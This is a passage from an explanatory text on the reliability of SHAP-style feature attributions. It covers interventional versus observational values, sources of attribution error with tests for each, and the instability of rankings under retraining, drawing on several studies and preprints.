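Frye and colleagues compared two neural networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained the second to depend less on the sex column, and the two networks made the same prediction on 98.5 percent of the data. The overall interventional value of sex was zero for the second network, while the observational values were similar for both networks. More generally, a model's behaviour on inputs outside the data can make interventional explanations misleading.

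The auditor can answer the two questions more directly. Changing the sex column in each record and rerunning the model shows whether the column affects individual outputs. Comparing average outputs for men and women shows whether the groups get different results, whatever the cause.

Even with a stricter definition of zero importance, individual records still need to be checked. *Null importance* (2026), a preprint, defines a feature as causally null if setting it to any of its values leaves the distribution of the outcome unchanged. Suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of two independent fair bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. The first bit is causally null because the output is 1 half the time whether that bit is set to 0 or 1, but flipping it changes the output for every input.

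Sampling cannot show that an attribution is exactly zero, because an estimate of 0 with a margin of 0.01 is also consistent with a small effect. For forests that predict by vote, deciding whether an attribution is exactly zero is NP-hard.

### Telling the errors apart

An attribution can be wrong for four separate reasons, and each calls for a different test:

| Source of error | How it shows | How to test for it |
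|---|---|---|
| The wrong quantity | Exact calculation doesn't help | Add a column that the model doesn't read but that copies one it does. Only the observational rule gives it credit |
| A shortcut passed off as exact | Models that compute the same function get different attributions for the same data | Compare with a calculation over all coalitions on a small dataset |
| Sampling error | Results change from run to run | Repeat the run. Four times as many draws should halve the spread |
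| A badly learned conditional distribution | Results settle down as draws increase, but change with the learning method | Compare methods on held-out rows, or use simulated data with a known answer |

Path-dependent TreeSHAP is an example of a shortcut. On survey data about drug use, Frye and colleagues found that its values roughly followed the interventional ones but gave more credit to the most predictive feature. This fits how the algorithm works, since trees tend to test predictive features first.

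Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP library's output with exact values for decision trees on six datasets. They drew the inputs uniformly, so the features were independent and the choice between the two rules made no difference. The library ranked every pair of features correctly for only 113 of 3,200 inputs. Some of the mismatches may come from features with equal exact values, since even a tiny numerical error puts them in an arbitrary order.

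A badly learned distribution is the hardest of the four to notice because the results can look stable. Surrogate regression trains one network for all coalitions, and Yeh and colleagues prove that the network with the lowest possible training error just reproduces the averages of matching rows in the training data. If no value repeats in that data, attributions computed from these averages split the credit equally among the features.

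Held-out rows can expose this problem. A network that has memorised its training rows predicts their outputs almost perfectly from a single feature, but does badly on new rows. Because the true v(S) has the smallest expected squared error, if one method has a lower error than another on enough held-out rows, its estimates of v(S) are closer to the truth on average. The comparison doesn't show how close they are, because even the true v(S) can't predict the output perfectly.

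### Retraining, reliability and reporting

A correct explanation of one model may not hold for the next version. *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), argues that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be at once faithful to the model, stable under retraining and free of ties. If two features are interchangeable, a model trained with one random seed may rely more on the first and a model trained with another seed may rely more on the second, so a faithful ranking has to change. The preprint reports unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets.

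The paper's proofs were checked by computer, but its more detailed results also rest on assumptions about training, for example that a feature's attribution is proportional to how often the model uses it. According to the paper, observational attribution does not solve the problem when features have equal causal effects. In the copied-feature example, it gives both features 0.25 under either model, so the attributions are stable but tied. The paper's own remedy, averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models, also produces ties.

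Caraker and colleagues conclude that SHAP-based audits for indirect discrimination are unreliable when features are strongly correlated. This unreliability is a serious problem for conclusions about a training procedure or the world. It matters less to an applicant refused by a particular model, who needs an explanation of that model even if retraining would produce a different model.

Another preprint, *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, proposes a stability score of 1/(1 + Δ). Here Δ is the average distance between an explanation and those obtained after small changes, such as noise in the input, a redundant feature, a model update or a shift in the data. A perfectly stable explanation scores 1.

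The score depends on the scale of the attributions if the distance does. For example, Δ = 0.1 gives a score of 0.91, but writing the same attributions as percentages raises Δ to 10 and lowers the score to 0.09. A method that always returned the same list of numbers would score 1 without explaining anything. The preprint presents its score as an addition to tests of faithfulness, which such a method would fail.

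The survey by Sarpong and Commey, also a preprint, concludes that every attribution method relies on assumptions. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices behind an attribution, including the value function and the reference data.
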